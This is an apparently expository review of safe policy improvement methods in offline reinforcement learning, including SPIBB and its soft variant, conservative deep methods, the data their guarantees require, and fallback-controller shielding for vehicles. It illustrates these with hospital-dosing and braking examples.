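The argument for strict SPIBB is harder over many steps, because the new policy may act differently from the baseline after a copied action. The proof therefore treats a well-tested action and any uncertain actions that directly follow it as one long action. If the baseline produced the records, each record of the well-tested action also includes what the baseline did next, so the long action has just as many records. This gives an SPI guarantee with a tolerance ζ that shrinks as N∧ grows, but the thresholds in the experiments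 are far too low for ζ to be useful. An earlier theorem by Petrik and colleagues required enough records of every action in every state, but even in very small problems, some action in some state usually has no records.

Newer methods still build on SPIBB, including the one in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025). Galesloot and colleagues combine SPIBB with a shield.

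### Tests on a small grid

Laroche and colleagues first tested SPIBB on a 5×5 grid, where an agent starts in one corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner. Each move goes in the chosen direction 75% of the time, in the opposite direction 5%, and to each side 10%. The baseline's performance is 0.4 and the best possible is 0.6. For each dataset size, from 10 to 10,000 trajectories, they repeated the experiment 100,000 times with fresh data and computed the true performance of every learned policy. They report the mean and the 1% CVaR, which is the average over the worst 1% of runs.

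Ordinary learning picks the best policy in the estimated model, however few records support it. On average it beat the baseline but fell well short of the optimum, and its worst 1% of runs were very poor, at times even with large datasets. The grid has only 100 combinations of state and action, but the baseline takes some actions so rarely that even a large dataset may contain only one or two examples of them. A single lucky outcome can then make a bad action look good.

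With N∧ = 5, relaxed SPIBB kept its 1% CVaR above the baseline at every dataset size. Strict SPIBB performed slightly worse and fell just below the baseline with only 10 trajectories and a low threshold. At N∧ = 20, both versions were safe and still came close to the optimum on large datasets.

The strongest competitor was the reward-adjusted MDP (RaMDP), which subtracts a penalty of κ/√N from the reward of an action with N records. Its mean performance matched relaxed SPIBB's, but some of its runs on small datasets were catastrophic. It was also hard to tune. At κ = 0.002 it behaved much like ordinary learning, and at 0.004 it avoided the goal because few records came from the states nearby. A robust planner, which maximises performance in the worst plausible model, also stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful.

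The test conditions were not entirely equal across methods. Laroche and colleagues ran HCPI at δ = 0.9, a confidence of only 10%, because this gave the best compromise between mean performance and safety. RaMDP and the robust planner have their own safety tests, but these failed every time, so applying them would always have returned the baseline. The published results therefore show both methods without their safety tests.

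A second experiment dropped the assumption that the baseline produced the data. A policy that moved at random collected the trajectories, while SPIBB still copied the original baseline. Random moves cover the grid more evenly, and ordinary learning became safe with 100 trajectories. Both versions of SPIBB still did better than their competitors, but they were not completely safe when there were 20 or fewer trajectories and N∧ was 10 or below.

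The strict version now did slightly better than the relaxed one. A sensible baseline tends to take good actions often and bad ones rarely, so a low count in its data is a sign that an action is poor. Relaxed SPIBB benefits from this when it drops uncertain actions that look bad. In data from a random policy, how often an action appears is unrelated to its quality.

### Poor and good baselines

To vary the quality of the baseline, Laroche and colleagues generated random MDPs. Each has 50 states (an appendix gives 25) and four actions, and each action can lead to four different states. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, which is the state that is hardest to reach from the start. A number η sets the baseline's performance:

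ρ(π_b) = η · ρ(optimal policy) + (1 − η) · ρ(uniform policy),

where the uniform policy takes every action with equal probability. If the uniform policy scores 0.2 and the optimal policy 0.6, a baseline with η = 0.1 scores 0.24 and one with η = 0.9 scores 0.56. To build a baseline, the researchers made the optimal policy more random, then repeatedly picked a state and shifted some probability from its best action to another, until performance fell to the target.

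With a poor baseline (η = 0.1), ordinary learning and RaMDP performed best both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets but caught up on larger ones. Acting on even a rough estimate of the best actions usually improves on a policy that is barely better than random. Such a baseline also produces good data for learning, because it tries every action. For example, if it visits a state 32 times and takes each of the four actions eight times, SPIBB with N∧ = 10 marks all four as uncertain and keeps acting nearly at random there, although eight tries of each may be enough to show that one is much better.

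With a very good baseline (η = 0.9), the methods had similar mean results, with relaxed SPIBB first, followed by RaMDP, strict SPIBB and ordinary learning. SPIBB's advantage was clearer in the worst 1% of runs, where every method except its two versions fell well below the baseline.

The cause is again the number of records. A good baseline might visit a state 100 times, choosing the best action 94 times and each of three others twice. The estimate for the best action is reliable, but the estimates for the other three could be almost anything, and two lucky outcomes are enough to make one of them look better. Ordinary learning then replaces a nearly perfect choice with a bad one. Strict SPIBB can only move probability between well-tested actions, and this state has only one, so the policy there doesn't change.

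Laroche and colleagues report these losses on a scale where the baseline scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 1, so the same negative score means a smaller loss when the baseline is closer to optimal. In the example with 0.2 and 0.6, one unit on this scale is 0.36 when η = 0.1 and 0.04 when η = 0.9. A score of −0.5 against the second baseline therefore means a performance of 0.54 instead of 0.56. Laroche and colleagues similarly note that a score of −0.5 in SPIBB's own worst runs is still good performance, and that their theorem allows for such a loss.

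Another experiment compared relaxed SPIBB with RaMDP for nine values of η and datasets of 10 to 2,000 trajectories. With N∧ = 10, relaxed SPIBB was safe in every combination, as measured by 1% CVaR. RaMDP fell below the baseline in a large part of the range, when the baseline was good or the dataset small. At η = 0.9, relaxed SPIBB became slightly unsafe only when N∧ was very low.

A hospital choosing between these methods doesn't know its η, because it can estimate how well its sliding scale performs but not how well the best possible policy would. Using SPIBB when the sliding scale is poor slows improvement, while using ordinary learning when the scale is good may lead the hospital to adopt a policy that treats patients worse than the scale does. The second mistake is usually more serious, which favours SPIBB unless there is strong evidence that current practice is bad.

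The poor baselines in the experiments are also easier to improve on than a fixed protocol would be. A baseline with η = 0.1 acts almost at random, so it eventually produces records of every action. If a written protocol always gives the same wrong dose, there are no records of other doses, and SPIBB will copy the mistake no matter how many patients the hospital treats.

In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) tested a hand-designed baseline of middling quality. In the Wet Chicken problem, a boat receives more reward the closer it stays to a waterfall, but has to start again if it goes over. The baseline steers for the middle of the river, paddles back once there, and acts at random 10% of the time. It scores 29.8, compared with 20.7 for random actions and 43.1 for the optimal policy, so η is about 0.4.

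Over 10,000 runs, RaMDP had the best mean. Methods that limit how far the policy may move from the baseline, including SPIBB, had the best 1% CVaR, while the 1% CVaR of ordinary learning was too low to appear on the graph. So the advantage in the worst runs doesn't require a nearly optimal baseline. Scholl and colleagues chose the best setting for each method by searching on the benchmark. A hospital can't do this, because it would have to try the policies on patients.

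### From counts to neural networks

In a task with continuous states, such as positions and speeds, the same state almost never occurs twice, so almost every count is zero or one. Laroche and colleagues replaced counts with pseudo-counts for a simulated helicopter that has to land near a target. A record of the same action adds 1 to the pseudo-count if its state is identical, less if its state is further away, and nothing beyond a fixed distance. They also replaced the estimated model with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates action values. The baseline was a partly trained DQN with some randomness added.

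In 300 runs per setting, an ordinary DQN trained on the records did much worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10% of runs received the lowest possible score, −1. The SPIBB version improved on the baseline's mean with any threshold of 1 or more. With thresholds of 8 or more, its worst 10% of runs also beat the baseline's. With less random noise in the helicopter's motion, the baseline performed better, leaving SPIBB less room to improve on it.

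SPIBB's proof doesn't cover neural networks or pseudo-counts, so this evidence is purely experimental. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) note that most SPI guarantees concern offline learning with a finite table of states. They prove related results for deep learning, but their system keeps collecting new data and compares each update with its current policy. A hospital with only a fixed set of records could not use these results.

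### When the baseline's probabilities are unknown

Like importance weighting, SPIBB needs the baseline's probabilities, which a hospital doesn't have for its clinicians. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes estimate these probabilities from the records in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2020). If clinicians gave four units in 5 of 20 similar cases, the estimated probability is 25%. If they never took an action in a state that appears in the records, its estimated probability there is zero, so SPIBB never takes it in that state.

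Simão and colleagues prove that SPIBB with an estimated baseline keeps a guarantee against the true baseline, but with a larger tolerance and a higher error probability. The addition to the tolerance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trajectories, and raising N∧ does not reduce it. A thousand hourly records from ten patients reduce it less than a thousand from a hundred patients, because the hours of one stay depend on each other. They explain that some such addition is unavoidable, because without it one could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and claim an improvement on that policy.

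On random MDPs with η = 0.9, using an estimated baseline instead of the true one did little harm. SPIBB's mean performance was even slightly higher with the estimate, probably because estimation errors make the copied policy better in some states and worse in others, and SPIBB can choose actions that lead to the better ones. With few trajectories, its worst runs with the estimate were about as bad as those of the estimated baseline itself, but at around 100 trajectories they matched those of SPIBB with the true baseline.

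The loss was larger on the helicopter task. Simão and colleagues tried two estimates of the baseline, one from a neural network trained to predict the baseline's actions and one from pseudo-counts. The true baseline scores 2.27 on average.

| Method | Runs better than the true baseline, 3,000 records | Mean score, 3,000 records | Runs better than the true baseline, 10,000 records | Mean score, 10,000 records |
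|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, true baseline | 92.8% | 2.85 | 99.2% | 3.34 |
| SPIBB, neural-network estimate | 58.2% | 2.29 | 97.3% | 2.97 |
| SPIBB, pseudo-count estimate | 51.4% | 2.23 | 93.0% | 2.75 |
| RaMDP | 0.6% | 0.37 | 87.6% | 3.16 |
| Ordinary DQN | 0.1% | −0.77 | 7.6% | 0.25 |

With 3,000 records, SPIBB with an estimated baseline did little more than match the true baseline. (Scores vary between evaluations, so the true baseline itself exceeds its own average about half the time.) To do even this, SPIBB had to improve somewhat on the two estimated baselines, which scored only 1.47 and 1.22 on their own. With 10,000 records, RaMDP had a higher mean than SPIBB with either estimate, but its worst 1% of runs scored 0.23 or less, compared with 2.15 or less for SPIBB with the neural-network estimate.

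*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) reports a less encouraging result from a 10×10 grid where the baseline acts perfectly except in a few states, in which it takes the worst action 90% of the time. SPIBB's worst results became clearly worse when it had to estimate this baseline. The paper's own method recommends an action only if the action has at least N∧ records and its estimated value is no lower than the average under current practice in that state. Where no action qualifies, the method returns "defer" and the clinician decides. Because the clinician carries out the baseline, the method doesn't have to copy it.

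On intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure, and with N∧ = 50, this method deferred to the clinicians more than 95% of the time. It was the only method compared whose estimated performance was higher than the clinicians'. It makes so few recommendations that a physician can easily review them. But deferring only works when someone is present to make the decision, and estimating the method's performance from records still requires the probabilities with which clinicians chose their actions.

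### Records from several clinicians

Simão and colleagues' theorem assumes that a single policy produced all the trajectories, but hospital records usually mix the habits of many clinicians. If clinician A gives two units to a certain kind of patient, clinician B gives four, and each treats half of these patients, the estimated baseline gives each dose half the time. It may also switch between the doses from one hour to the next, which neither clinician does.

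If the recorded state contains everything that affects the outcome, this pooled policy performs about as well as the two clinicians do on average. But the average may be the wrong standard. If A and B treat equal numbers of patients and perform at −0.6 and −1.4, the pooled baseline performs at −1.0. A new policy at −0.8 improves on that baseline, but A's patients would be worse off. The result also depends on how many patients each clinician treated. If A had treated three quarters of them, the pooled baseline would have performed at −0.8, and the new policy would have shown no gain.

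The hospital therefore has to choose which policy to improve on before it estimates anything. It could use only A's records, but halving the number of trajectories increases the extra tolerance for estimating the baseline by about 41%. The hospital still has to make this choice if it defers to the clinician on duty, because a recommendation that beats the pooled average may be worse than what A would have done.

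### Soft bootstrapping

A fixed threshold treats an action with 10 records as unknown and one with 11 as fully tested. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the threshold with a budget. Their method, Soft-SPIBB, lets the learner change any probability, but every change has a cost, and the total in each state must not exceed ε:

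Σ e(s,a) · |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over the actions and e(s,a) is an error bound that is proportional to 1/√N for an action with N records.

In the four-action example, let e = 1/√N. The errors are then 0.58, 0.14, 0.13 and 0.50. Moving a probability of 0.1 from action 2 to action 3 uses 0.1 × (0.14 + 0.13) = 0.027 of the budget, while moving it to action 4 uses 0.064. With a budget of 0.11, the best choice is the strict SPIBB policy, which has an estimated value of 3.0. A budget of 0.18 allows the relaxed policy, with an estimated value of 3.2. With a budget of 0.3, more than half the probability goes to action 4, which has four records, and a budget of 0.56 allows the greedy policy.

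Finding the best use of the budget exactly requires solving a linear program in every state. Nadjahi and colleagues mostly use a faster approximation, which moves probability from the action with the lowest value to the one with the largest gain per unit of error. On random MDPs with η = 0.9, the approximation beat both versions of SPIBB, in the mean and in the worst 1% of runs. In Simão and colleagues' helicopter tests with 3,000 records, it improved on the true baseline in 99.0% of runs when it was given that baseline, compared with 92.8% for SPIBB. With the neural-network estimate of the baseline, the rates were 76.0% and 58.2%.

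Nadjahi and colleagues also presented Soft-SPIBB as provably safe. The proof assumes a limit on how much uncertainty grows from one step to the next. Under the baseline, the expected error of the next state and action must be at most κ times the error of the current ones, for some constant κ below 1/γ. With γ = 0.95, the expected error can grow by at most about 5% per step.

Scholl and colleagues found a simple environment where this is false. Its one starting state has a single action, which leads to one of n final states with equal probability. If n is 2 and the data contain 100 visits to the start and 50 to each final state, the error is proportional to 1/√100 = 0.10 at the start and 1/√50 = 0.14 one step later, an increase of 41%. An uneven split increases the error more, to an average of 0.21 with 90 and 10 visits. In general, the error grows by a factor of at least √n, so two final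 states violate the assumption for any γ above 0.707, and more final states violate it for smaller values of γ.

With only one action there is only one possible policy, so Soft-SPIBB cannot do any harm in this environment. The example refutes the assumption, and therefore the proof, without showing that the algorithm is dangerous. But the assumption is easy to break, because visits divide in this way whenever an action has several possible outcomes. Scholl and colleagues also checked the random MDPs from the original experiments, which had used a discount factor of 0.95. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no baseline and dataset that satisfied the assumption throughout.

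Scholl and colleagues' repair builds on another theorem by Nadjahi and colleagues, which doesn't need the assumption but requires the new policy to be *advantageous*. This means that in every state, the average estimated value of an action, weighted by the policy's action probabilities, must be at least as high for the new policy as for the baseline. All values are computed as if the baseline took over after the action. The original algorithm doesn't enforce this requirement after its first round of improvement, so Scholl and colleagues added it as a constraint. They also estimated an action's value as the average return that followed it in the records, because the error bound in the proof applies to averages of independent observations and not to values from an estimated model.

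In the repaired proof, the difference in performance between the new policy and the baseline is a sum, over the states that the new policy visits, of the changes in action probabilities times the actions' true values under the baseline. Each true value is its estimate plus an error, so the sum splits into two parts. The estimate part cannot be negative, because the policy is advantageous. The budget limits the error part to at most ε · G_max in each state, where G_max is the largest possible size of a return. Adding up the discounted steps multiplies this bound by 1/(1 − γ), so with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return from any state is at most ε · G_max / (1 − γ) below the baseline's.

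The new constraint can rule out improvements that need two changes together, such as a lower dose now and an earlier glucose check afterwards. This can happen if the lower dose looks worse when the baseline handles everything that follows. The theorem also requires independent returns for each action, but returns from several hours of the same patient's stay overlap.

In Scholl and colleagues' experiments, the repaired version did almost as well as the original. A third version, which counts a change against the budget only when it raises a probability, did best of the SPIBB family on both benchmarks, in the mean and in the worst 1% of runs. Like relaxed SPIBB, it has no proof of safety. To get the best performance, Scholl and colleagues ran even the repaired version with δ = 1, where its theorem guarantees nothing.

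## How much data the improvement guarantee needs

The guarantee for SPIBB comes with a formula for the tolerance ζ. For a task with |S| states and |A| actions, whose returns lie between −V_max and V_max, Laroche and colleagues prove that strict SPIBB satisfies the SPI condition with

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (2/N∧) · ln( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ ) ) − G.

The estimated gain, G, is the new policy's performance in the estimated model minus the baseline's in the same model. If G is larger than the first term, ζ is negative, and the theorem certifies a real improvement. Otherwise, the theorem only limits how much worse the new policy can be than the baseline.

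The square root limits the error in the estimated transition probabilities of an action with N∧ records. The error is the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities. If a dose leads to low, normal or high glucose with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the model estimates 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the error is 0.2. The error reaches its maximum of 2 when the model puts all the probability on outcomes that never happen. The logarithm contains |S||A| because the limit has to hold for every action in every state at once, and 2^|S| because it has to hold for every set of possible next states, of which there are 2^|S|.

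The factor in front converts errors in probabilities into errors in returns. An error of e in the probabilities can change the expected value of the next state by up to e · V_max, and the same can happen at every later step, which contributes the factor 1/(1 − γ). The 4 is the sum of 2 for the error in estimating the new policy's performance and 2 for the error in estimating the baseline's.

### The bound on the small grid

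Laroche and colleagues' 5×5 grid has 25 states and 4 actions, and its returns lie between 0 and 1, so V_max = 1. With γ = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and N∧ = 20, the factor in front is 80, the logarithm is 24.9 and the square root is 1.58, so the first term is about 126. G is at most 1, so the theorem's bound on the loss is at least 125, although no policy can lose more than 1 on this task. SPIBB still did well in the tests at N∧ = 20.

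Certifying an improvement on the grid would take far more data than the tests used. The best policy scores only 0.2 more than the baseline, so the first term would have to fall below about 0.2. That requires a threshold of 8 million records, but the largest test datasets had 10,000 trajectories.

To plan a study, one can solve the formula for N∧. G is available only after the algorithm has run, so the usual choice is to set it to zero:

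N∧ = 32V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) · ln( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ ).

With 100 states and ζ = 0.1, and everything else as before, the guarantee needs about 100 million records for each action in each state where the policy may change. If each record covers one hour of one patient's care, that is over 11,000 patient-years for one dose in one kind of situation.

In this formula, raising the confidence level by reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.001 adds only 6% to the data requirement. Greater precision and a longer horizon increase it much more. Halving ζ quadruples the requirement, and raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies it by 25, even if V_max stays the same.

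### Certified and observed improvement

The bound is so loose partly because it has to hold for every environment with the given numbers of states and actions. The proof allows every estimated probability to be wrong by the maximum amount, always in the direction that makes the new policy look best. In most environments, many of these errors cancel out. The formula also doesn't account for how much the policy has changed. If no action reaches the threshold, SPIBB returns the baseline, so performance cannot drop, but the first term is still 126.

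The good results on the grid therefore show only how SPIBB performs on that grid. Laroche and colleagues could check every policy's true performance because they had built the environment, but a hospital cannot do this for a policy that SPIBB produces from its records. The hospital can choose N∧ = 20 because that worked on benchmarks, but its confidence then depends on how similar its patients are to the benchmarks, not on δ.

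One way to get a certificate with less data is to use SPIBB only for proposing a candidate policy, which is then tested on held-out records as in HCPI. The test's lower bound doesn't depend on the number of states, but importance weighting needs a lot of data when runs are long.

### Splitting each outcome into yes-or-no questions

The term 2^|S| makes the data requirement grow roughly in proportion to the number of states. It allows for the possibility that any action can lead to any state. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes this term by rewriting the task so that every action has at most two outcomes.

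In the original task, one dose leads to low, normal or high glucose with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. In the rewritten task, the same dose leads to low glucose with probability 0.2 and to an auxiliary state with probability 0.8. From the auxiliary state, glucose is normal with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and high with probability 0.375. The overall probabilities are unchanged, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 and 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3. The auxiliary state has only one action, gives no reward and adds no discounting, so every policy performs exactly as it did in the original task.

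The records can be split in the same way. If 100 patients received the dose and 20 had low glucose afterwards, the first question has 100 records and the second has the remaining 80. This creates no new information, but each question now has only two possible answers, so 2² replaces 2^|S|. The bound must also cover the auxiliary states, of which there can be nearly |S|²|A|. With both changes, the logarithm becomes ln(8|S|²|A|²/δ), which grows very slowly with the number of states. The rewriting is used only in the proof, and SPIBB still runs on the original records.

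A yes-or-no question also has just one unknown probability, so Wienhöft and colleagues can replace the general inequality with a tighter interval computed from the beta distribution. The table gives N∧ under each of the three formulas for ζ = 0.1, 4 actions, and the same V_max, γ and δ as above.

| States | Original SPIBB bound | Two-successor bound | Two-successor bound with beta intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
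| 25 | 32 million | 17 million | 12 million |
| 100 | 100 million | 21 million | 16 million |
| 1,000 | 902 million | 27 million | 22 million |

(*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* prints the two-successor formula with ζ where it should have ζ². For 100 states, that would give 2.1 million instead of 21 million.)

Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge that such numbers are still infeasible, so they tested their bounds indirectly. They chose a threshold for SPIBB, computed the ζ that it guarantees, and ran SPIBB again with the lower thresholds that their bounds allow for the same ζ. On the grid, the version with beta intervals began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data. The guarantees were too weak to be useful, so the experiment mainly shows that SPIBB's threshold could have been lower.

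### Choosing the settings by the theorem

Scholl and colleagues did the reverse, first fixing a useful guarantee and then testing what the algorithms could still achieve. They used the Wet Chicken problem, in which returns lie between 0 and 80, with a baseline that acts at random 20% of the time and scores 29.5. They required a guarantee that the new policy would score at most 8 points below the baseline.

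For SPIBB with δ = 0.05, this meant a threshold of N∧ = 1,832,114. With fewer than 10 million observations, SPIBB would have returned the baseline, so Scholl and colleagues left it out. They had earlier tuned SPIBB for performance on the same river, with a slightly less random baseline, and found that the best threshold was 7.

Two methods remained. The first was their repaired version of Soft-SPIBB, whose budget ε fixes the guarantee in advance. They tested it both with error bounds based only on counts and with bounds that also use the variance of the observed returns. The second, DUIPI, lowers each action's estimated value by a multiple of the estimate's standard deviation, and its guarantee depends on the data. The table shows the 1% CVaR over 10,000 runs.

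| Observations | Soft-SPIBB, counts only | Soft-SPIBB, with variance | Score guaranteed for Soft-SPIBB | DUIPI | Score guaranteed for DUIPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 21.5 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 21.5 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

With a million observations, even the worst runs of Soft-SPIBB beat the baseline by 2.6 or 5.9 points, but the certificate still allowed a loss of 8 points. A stricter certificate lowers performance. Halving ε raised the guaranteed score to 25.5 but reduced the two results in the last row to 30.9 and 33.2.

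DUIPI is the only method in the table with a guaranteed score above the baseline's, and it needed 500,000 observations for a problem with 25 states and 5 actions, an average of 4,000 for each action in each state. Its guarantee also rests on stronger assumptions, since it treats the action values as normally distributed and ignores correlations between the estimates. No guarantee failed in any run of these experiments, although a failure rate of 1% would have been acceptable. This is some evidence that DUIPI's assumptions are safe on this problem, and further evidence that the bounds are loose.

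### Using what is already known about the task

A hospital or engineer often knows something about how a system works before looking at any data. On a slippery grid, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same in every cell. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* uses such knowledge to pool records. The user specifies which state-action pairs share a set of transition probabilities, without having to know the probabilities, and SPIBB then counts the records for those pairs together.

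Pooling leaves the required N∧ unchanged but makes it easier to reach. Under ordinary SPIBB, twenty cells with 10 records each would all fall short of a threshold of 200, but pooling their records would let them all meet it. If all 400 state-action combinations in a 100-state task shared one distribution, an average of about 52,000 records per combination would meet the two-successor requirement of 21 million.

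The second technique removes actions that cannot be part of an optimal policy. For each state, it computes the return the agent can secure even if every uncertain transition goes as badly as possible, and the return each action could bring if everything went as well as possible. If one action secures at least 5 and another can never bring more than 3, the technique removes the latter. The calculation needs the rewards and a list of which transitions are possible, but no records. Removing these actions helps because SPIBB would otherwise keep copying the baseline's probability for a bad action that is rare in the data.

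The experiments used 1,024 random seeds per setting and mostly a threshold of 200. Pooling reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100 on the grid and in a rock-paper-scissors game against a biased opponent. Removing actions reduced it by a factor of up to 100, but had an effect in only two of the five environments. Combining the two techniques worked best in a taxi simulation, where both applied. Using an automated logic solver to find removable actions more exactly was impractical. On the 25-state grid, one solver took six hours to establish that a single action could not be removed, and another had found no answer after twelve hours.

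Pooling can make the worst runs worse, because an error in the shared estimate affects many states at once. In three environments, the worst runs fell further below the baseline than those of ordinary SPIBB, though a higher threshold reduced the problem. According to the paper, every loss stayed within the permitted ζ, but this is not very reassuring, because the permitted loss in the taxi simulation was about 2,895. With γ = 0.95, a threshold of 200 gives a ζ more than ten times the gap between the best and worst possible returns, so no result could have violated it.

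Knowing which states are unsafe can help too. Galesloot and colleagues found that adding a shield to SPI raised both average and worst-case performance, particularly when data were scarce.

### "Safe improvement" theorems for neural networks

Bounds that depend on visit counts are of little use for a system that learns from images, because almost every state is new. Several deep learning papers still include a theorem that guarantees "ζ-safe policy improvement", but how useful the guarantee is depends on the size of ζ.

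An influential early example is Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, designed to stop a learner from overrating actions that are rare in the data. In its basic form, each update lowers an action's estimated value by

α · ( π(a|s) / π̂(a|s) − 1 ),

where π̂ is the behaviour policy as estimated from the records and α sets the strength of the penalty. An action that the new policy takes four times as often as the clinicians did loses 3α, and one that it takes half as often gains 0.5α.

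CQL's tolerance, ζ, is a sampling-error term minus the estimated gain, as in SPIBB. Kumar and colleagues leave the constants in the sampling-error term unspecified, so a user cannot compute ζ. The theorem implies an actual improvement only if α is chosen so that the estimated gain exceeds the error. A larger α does not guarantee this, because it also keeps the policy closer to the data, where there is less to gain.

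Later methods have the same problem. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, penalise unfamiliar states instead of actions. Part of their error term grows with 1/(1 − γ)², and the term stays positive even if the new policy is identical to the old one. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *DOMAIN*, train partly on data generated by a learned model, so their penalty has to outweigh the model's errors as well as the sampling error. They argue that a large enough penalty will outweigh both, but the argument relies on approximating two distributions as equal. All of these methods can learn good policies from fixed datasets, but their theorems don't certify that a particular policy is better than the one that produced the data.

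DeepSPI, the system that Delgrange and colleagues presented in 2025, gives a more explicit account of what the guarantee requires. It learns a compact representation of each image, along with a world model that predicts rewards and next states in that representation. Their main theorem states that an update's improvement in the real environment is at least its improvement in the world model minus

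ζ = L · (E_R/γ + K · E_P) · ( 1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1 − γ) ).

L is the average length of an episode. E_R and E_P are the world model's average errors in predicting rewards and next states in the situations the current policy encounters. K measures how quickly values can change between similar representations, and D is the largest factor by which the update raises any action's probability.

The theorem requires D to be below 1/γ. With γ = 0.99, an update can raise any action's probability by at most about 1%, while common deep-learning algorithms allow 10% or 20%. The theorem also assumes that the representation stays fixed during the update, that episodes always end, and that similar representations lead to similar predictions.

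Even a very accurate model can give a large ζ. Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps, γ is 0.99 and D is 1.005, and the model predicts next states perfectly and rewards with an average error of 0.001. Then ζ is about 300. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, discounted returns lie between −100 and 100, so no update could lose more than 200 even without the guarantee. The guarantee also compares each new policy only with the one just before it, so the permitted losses can add up over many updates. A separate theorem by Delgrange and colleagues rules out any decline, but it assumes finitely many states and actions, exact knowledge of each action's value, and an exact solution at every update.

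In practice, DeepSPI replaces the limit on D with the clipping rule from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Clipping removes the incentive to move a probability outside the allowed range but doesn't prevent it. DeepSPI also subtracts the world model's prediction errors from the estimated benefit of each action, so that learning the representation is less likely to push the policy too far.

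The idea worked in a small maze built to test it. Two corridors end in similar-looking cells, and the same action brings a large reward in one and a large penalty in the other. PPO gave both cells the same representation and settled on a safe action with a return of about 4.8, while DeepSPI learned to tell them apart and reached a return of about 8.

Delgrange and colleagues then compared the methods on 57 Atari games, repeating the previous action 30% of the time to make the games less predictable. DeepSPI had higher aggregate scores than both PPO and a version of PPO with the same prediction tasks but no limit on how those tasks change the policy. It also predicted next states more accurately. Aggregate scores don't show how often an update made a policy worse, which is what the theorem is about. A variant called DreamSPI is closer to the theorem's setting because it improves the policy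 using only trajectories generated by the world model. It learned sensible behaviour in several games, but its median score was lower than that of the standard methods.

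## Switching to a fallback controller when an action cannot be shown safe

The guarantees described so far concern a policy's average performance, and the useful ones often need more records than a hospital has. A fallback controller supports a different claim, that the system never enters a forbidden state. The system checks each proposed action just before carrying it out, and a trusted controller acts instead if the check fails. The check requires a model of how the system responds, so most of the work concerns vehicles, aircraft and robots, where engineers know the physics fairly well.

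### The recoverable set

The *recoverable set* contains the states from which the fallback controller can keep the system safe from then on. It is usually smaller than the set of states that are safe now. For example, a car heading towards a wall at 30 m/s from 10 metres away has not hit anything yet, but ordinary brakes cannot stop it in time.

The run-time guarantee works as follows:

1. The system starts in the recoverable set.
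2. At each step, a monitor predicts every state that the proposed action could lead to. If all of them are in the recoverable set, the system carries out the action.
3. Otherwise the fallback acts. If it can keep the system safe from the current state, it can also do so from the state it reaches one step later, so that state is in the recoverable set too.

The system is therefore still in the recoverable set after the step, whichever controller acted, and by induction it stays there after every later step. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, gives this proof for systems that respond predictably to each action. The proof does not depend on the policy that proposes the actions, so engineers can retrain that policy, or replace it with a neural network that nobody understands, without redoing the proof.

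### Braking for an obstacle

Suppose a learned policy drives a car at a steady 30 m/s toward a stationary obstacle, and the fallback brakes in a straight line. A car braking at rate b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops. The monitor makes a decision every 0.5 seconds, during which the car covers 15 m. It can therefore approve another step at the same speed only if the obstacle is farther away than those 15 m plus the stopping distance.

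| | Fallback brakes at 8 m/s² | Fallback brakes at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance from 30 m/s | 56 m | 150 m |
| Distance needed to approve another step | 71 m | 165 m |
| Distance at which the fallback takes over, starting 200 m away | 65 m | 155 m |
| Time before the fallback takes over | 4.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Distance left when the car stops | 9 m | 5 m |

Both fallbacks prevent the collision, but the weaker one takes control three times as early. If the sensors can detect obstacles up to 120 m away, the car can drive at 40 m/s with the stronger fallback but only at about 25 m/s with the weaker one.

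A car travelling at 30 m/s, 100 m from the obstacle, is outside the weaker fallback's recoverable set. Even if its brakes can deliver 8 m/s², the set depends on what the fallback would do with those brakes.

### What the guarantee assumes

The first assumption is that the model is correct, or that its error has a known bound. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver 6 m/s² instead of 8, the car that starts braking 65 m from the obstacle needs 75 m to stop. It hits the obstacle at 11 m/s, even though the monitor's calculation was correct under its model. Setting the monitor's braking rate to 6 m/s² would prevent the collision, but the monitor would then approve another step only if the obstacle were at least 90 m away. The monitor also needs the obstacle's correct position. Bastani assumes accurate perception as well as known dynamics.

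If the system's behaviour is partly random, a monitor can require a high probability of recovery. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) learns the dynamics from experience and adds up the failure probabilities permitted across all steps. For a total risk of 1% over 1,000 steps, each check can allow a risk of only 0.001%. The method still assumes a fallback controller and a region in which that controller is known to be safe.

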